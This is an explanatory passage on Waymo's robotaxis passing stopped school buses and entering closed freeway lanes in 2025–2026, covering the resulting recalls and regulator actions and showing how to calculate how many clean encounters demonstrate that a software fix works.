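In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo driving round a stopped school bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October. NHTSA (2025) reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done this before.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and move off while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Neither the feature nor the change was dangerous alone, so testing each separately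 could have missed the problem.

Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, about a week after most of the fleet received the release. Engineers identified the cause in October and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. The Austin school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, a student was still in the road. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district in writing that updates were in place, though some cars may not yet have had the fix. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

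In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. Its safety chief said the updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). There was little evidence for that yet. The Washington Times (2025) reported on 12 December that Austin officials had found at least three violations since the fix was complete. Allowing for the Thanksgiving holiday, the old rate would have produced about four in that time.

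At least one later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the worker answered "No" and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Correcting the software's priorities could not have prevented the Waymo's violation.

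In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Some of these may have been recorded only because the school district and two federal agencies were now looking for them. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

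### How many clean encounters show that a fix holds

Suppose the cars illegally passed 1 stopped school bus in 1,000 before the fix. By the 3/r rule from the mileage calculation, with encounters in place of miles, it takes about 3,000 clean encounters in a row to show with 95% confidence that the fix has lowered the rate. If the fleet meets 100 stopped school buses on each school day, the test takes 30 school days, or six weeks. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it would take 30,000 encounters. (The rates are illustrative.)

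A useful but imperfect fix can fail the test. If it cuts the violation rate to 1 in 5,000 encounters, the chance of 3,000 encounters without a violation is only 55%. The operator should decide beforehand how many encounters to count and how many violations to allow, for the same reason that it sets a test distance before a road trial.

The encounters also have to include every way the car can fail. If the car asks a remote worker for help at 1 stopped bus in 50, then 3,000 clean encounters contain only 60 such requests. By the same rule, those 60 requests can exclude only error rates above 5% when the car asks for help.

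A similar test works for Waymo's citations. Its recall report lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, or 1.7 a week. At that rate, the roughly 20 school weeks from March to early November 2026 would have brought about 34 citations. Zero citations in that period would mean, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen to less than a tenth of what it was.

That is strong evidence if police and schools were looking as hard as before and the cars were still driving near school buses. But violations can go uncited, as the first known one did. Austin had also asked Waymo to stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times, and if it did, the cars would have had fewer chances to pass a stopped bus. We don't know how many stopped buses the cars met. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for each vehicle.

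### Closed freeway lanes

The second repeated failure began in Phoenix, where six Waymos drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks on two days in April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operating measures to help the cars handle closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction. The software had failed to recognise the roadworks or had given more weight to avoiding other hazards.

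Waymo stopped freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when detection was uncertain.

It didn't solve the problem. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 the next day.

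On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The department said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had made corrections. Waymo then halted freeway service everywhere. It filed a recall on 19 November but was still working on the remedy, The Straits Times reported. The company said none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury.

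Counting clean encounters is harder here, because cars can fail together. If the seven cars on 18 May met the same badly marked closure, they are closer to one failure than to seven. In the same way, a hundred cars that pass one well-marked closure correctly add little more than one clean encounter. Waymo should therefore count different closures. At an old failure rate of 1 closure in 1,000, and 20 new closures a night, 3,000 clean ones would take 150 nights. (Both figures are again illustrative.)

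The DMV will keep the ban until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo can collect that evidence without passengers, because it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. If a specialist takes over just before the cones, the takeover has to count as a failure unless a replay in simulation shows that the car would have stayed out of the coned-off area.

### A good average and a repeated failure

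The two records are compatible because the 25 violations that schools in Austin and Atlanta documented caused no crash, so they don't appear in the injury rate. Even if 1 illegal pass in 100 had injured a child, 25 passes would have added an expected 0.25 crashes to Waymo's 183, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers. A fleet can therefore handle a rare situation badly without visibly changing its average injury rate. Here the risk falls on children getting off buses, who gain little from safer intersections elsewhere.

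Fleet growth also makes crash totals harder to interpret. The *Los Angeles Times* article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per mile is falling.

Failures also repeat differently in a fleet. Human drivers pass school buses for many reasons, and a ticket corrects at most one driver. Waymo's August release gave every car that ran it the same fault. A correct fix can spread just as quickly, but a fix aimed at the wrong cause leaves the fault in the whole fleet.

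Five human drivers passed the school bus in Austin, which suggests that people set a low standard for the cars to meet. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses before it decided on the recall. The cars could well be better than people around school buses and still have a defect that NHTSA wants corrected.

An operator can catch such failures early by keeping a separate count for each situation and setting an alarm for it. Suppose its cars normally pass 1 stopped school bus in 10,000 illegally and meet 500 in a school week. Two violations in one week would happen by chance in about one week in 800, so the second should be enough to start an investigation.
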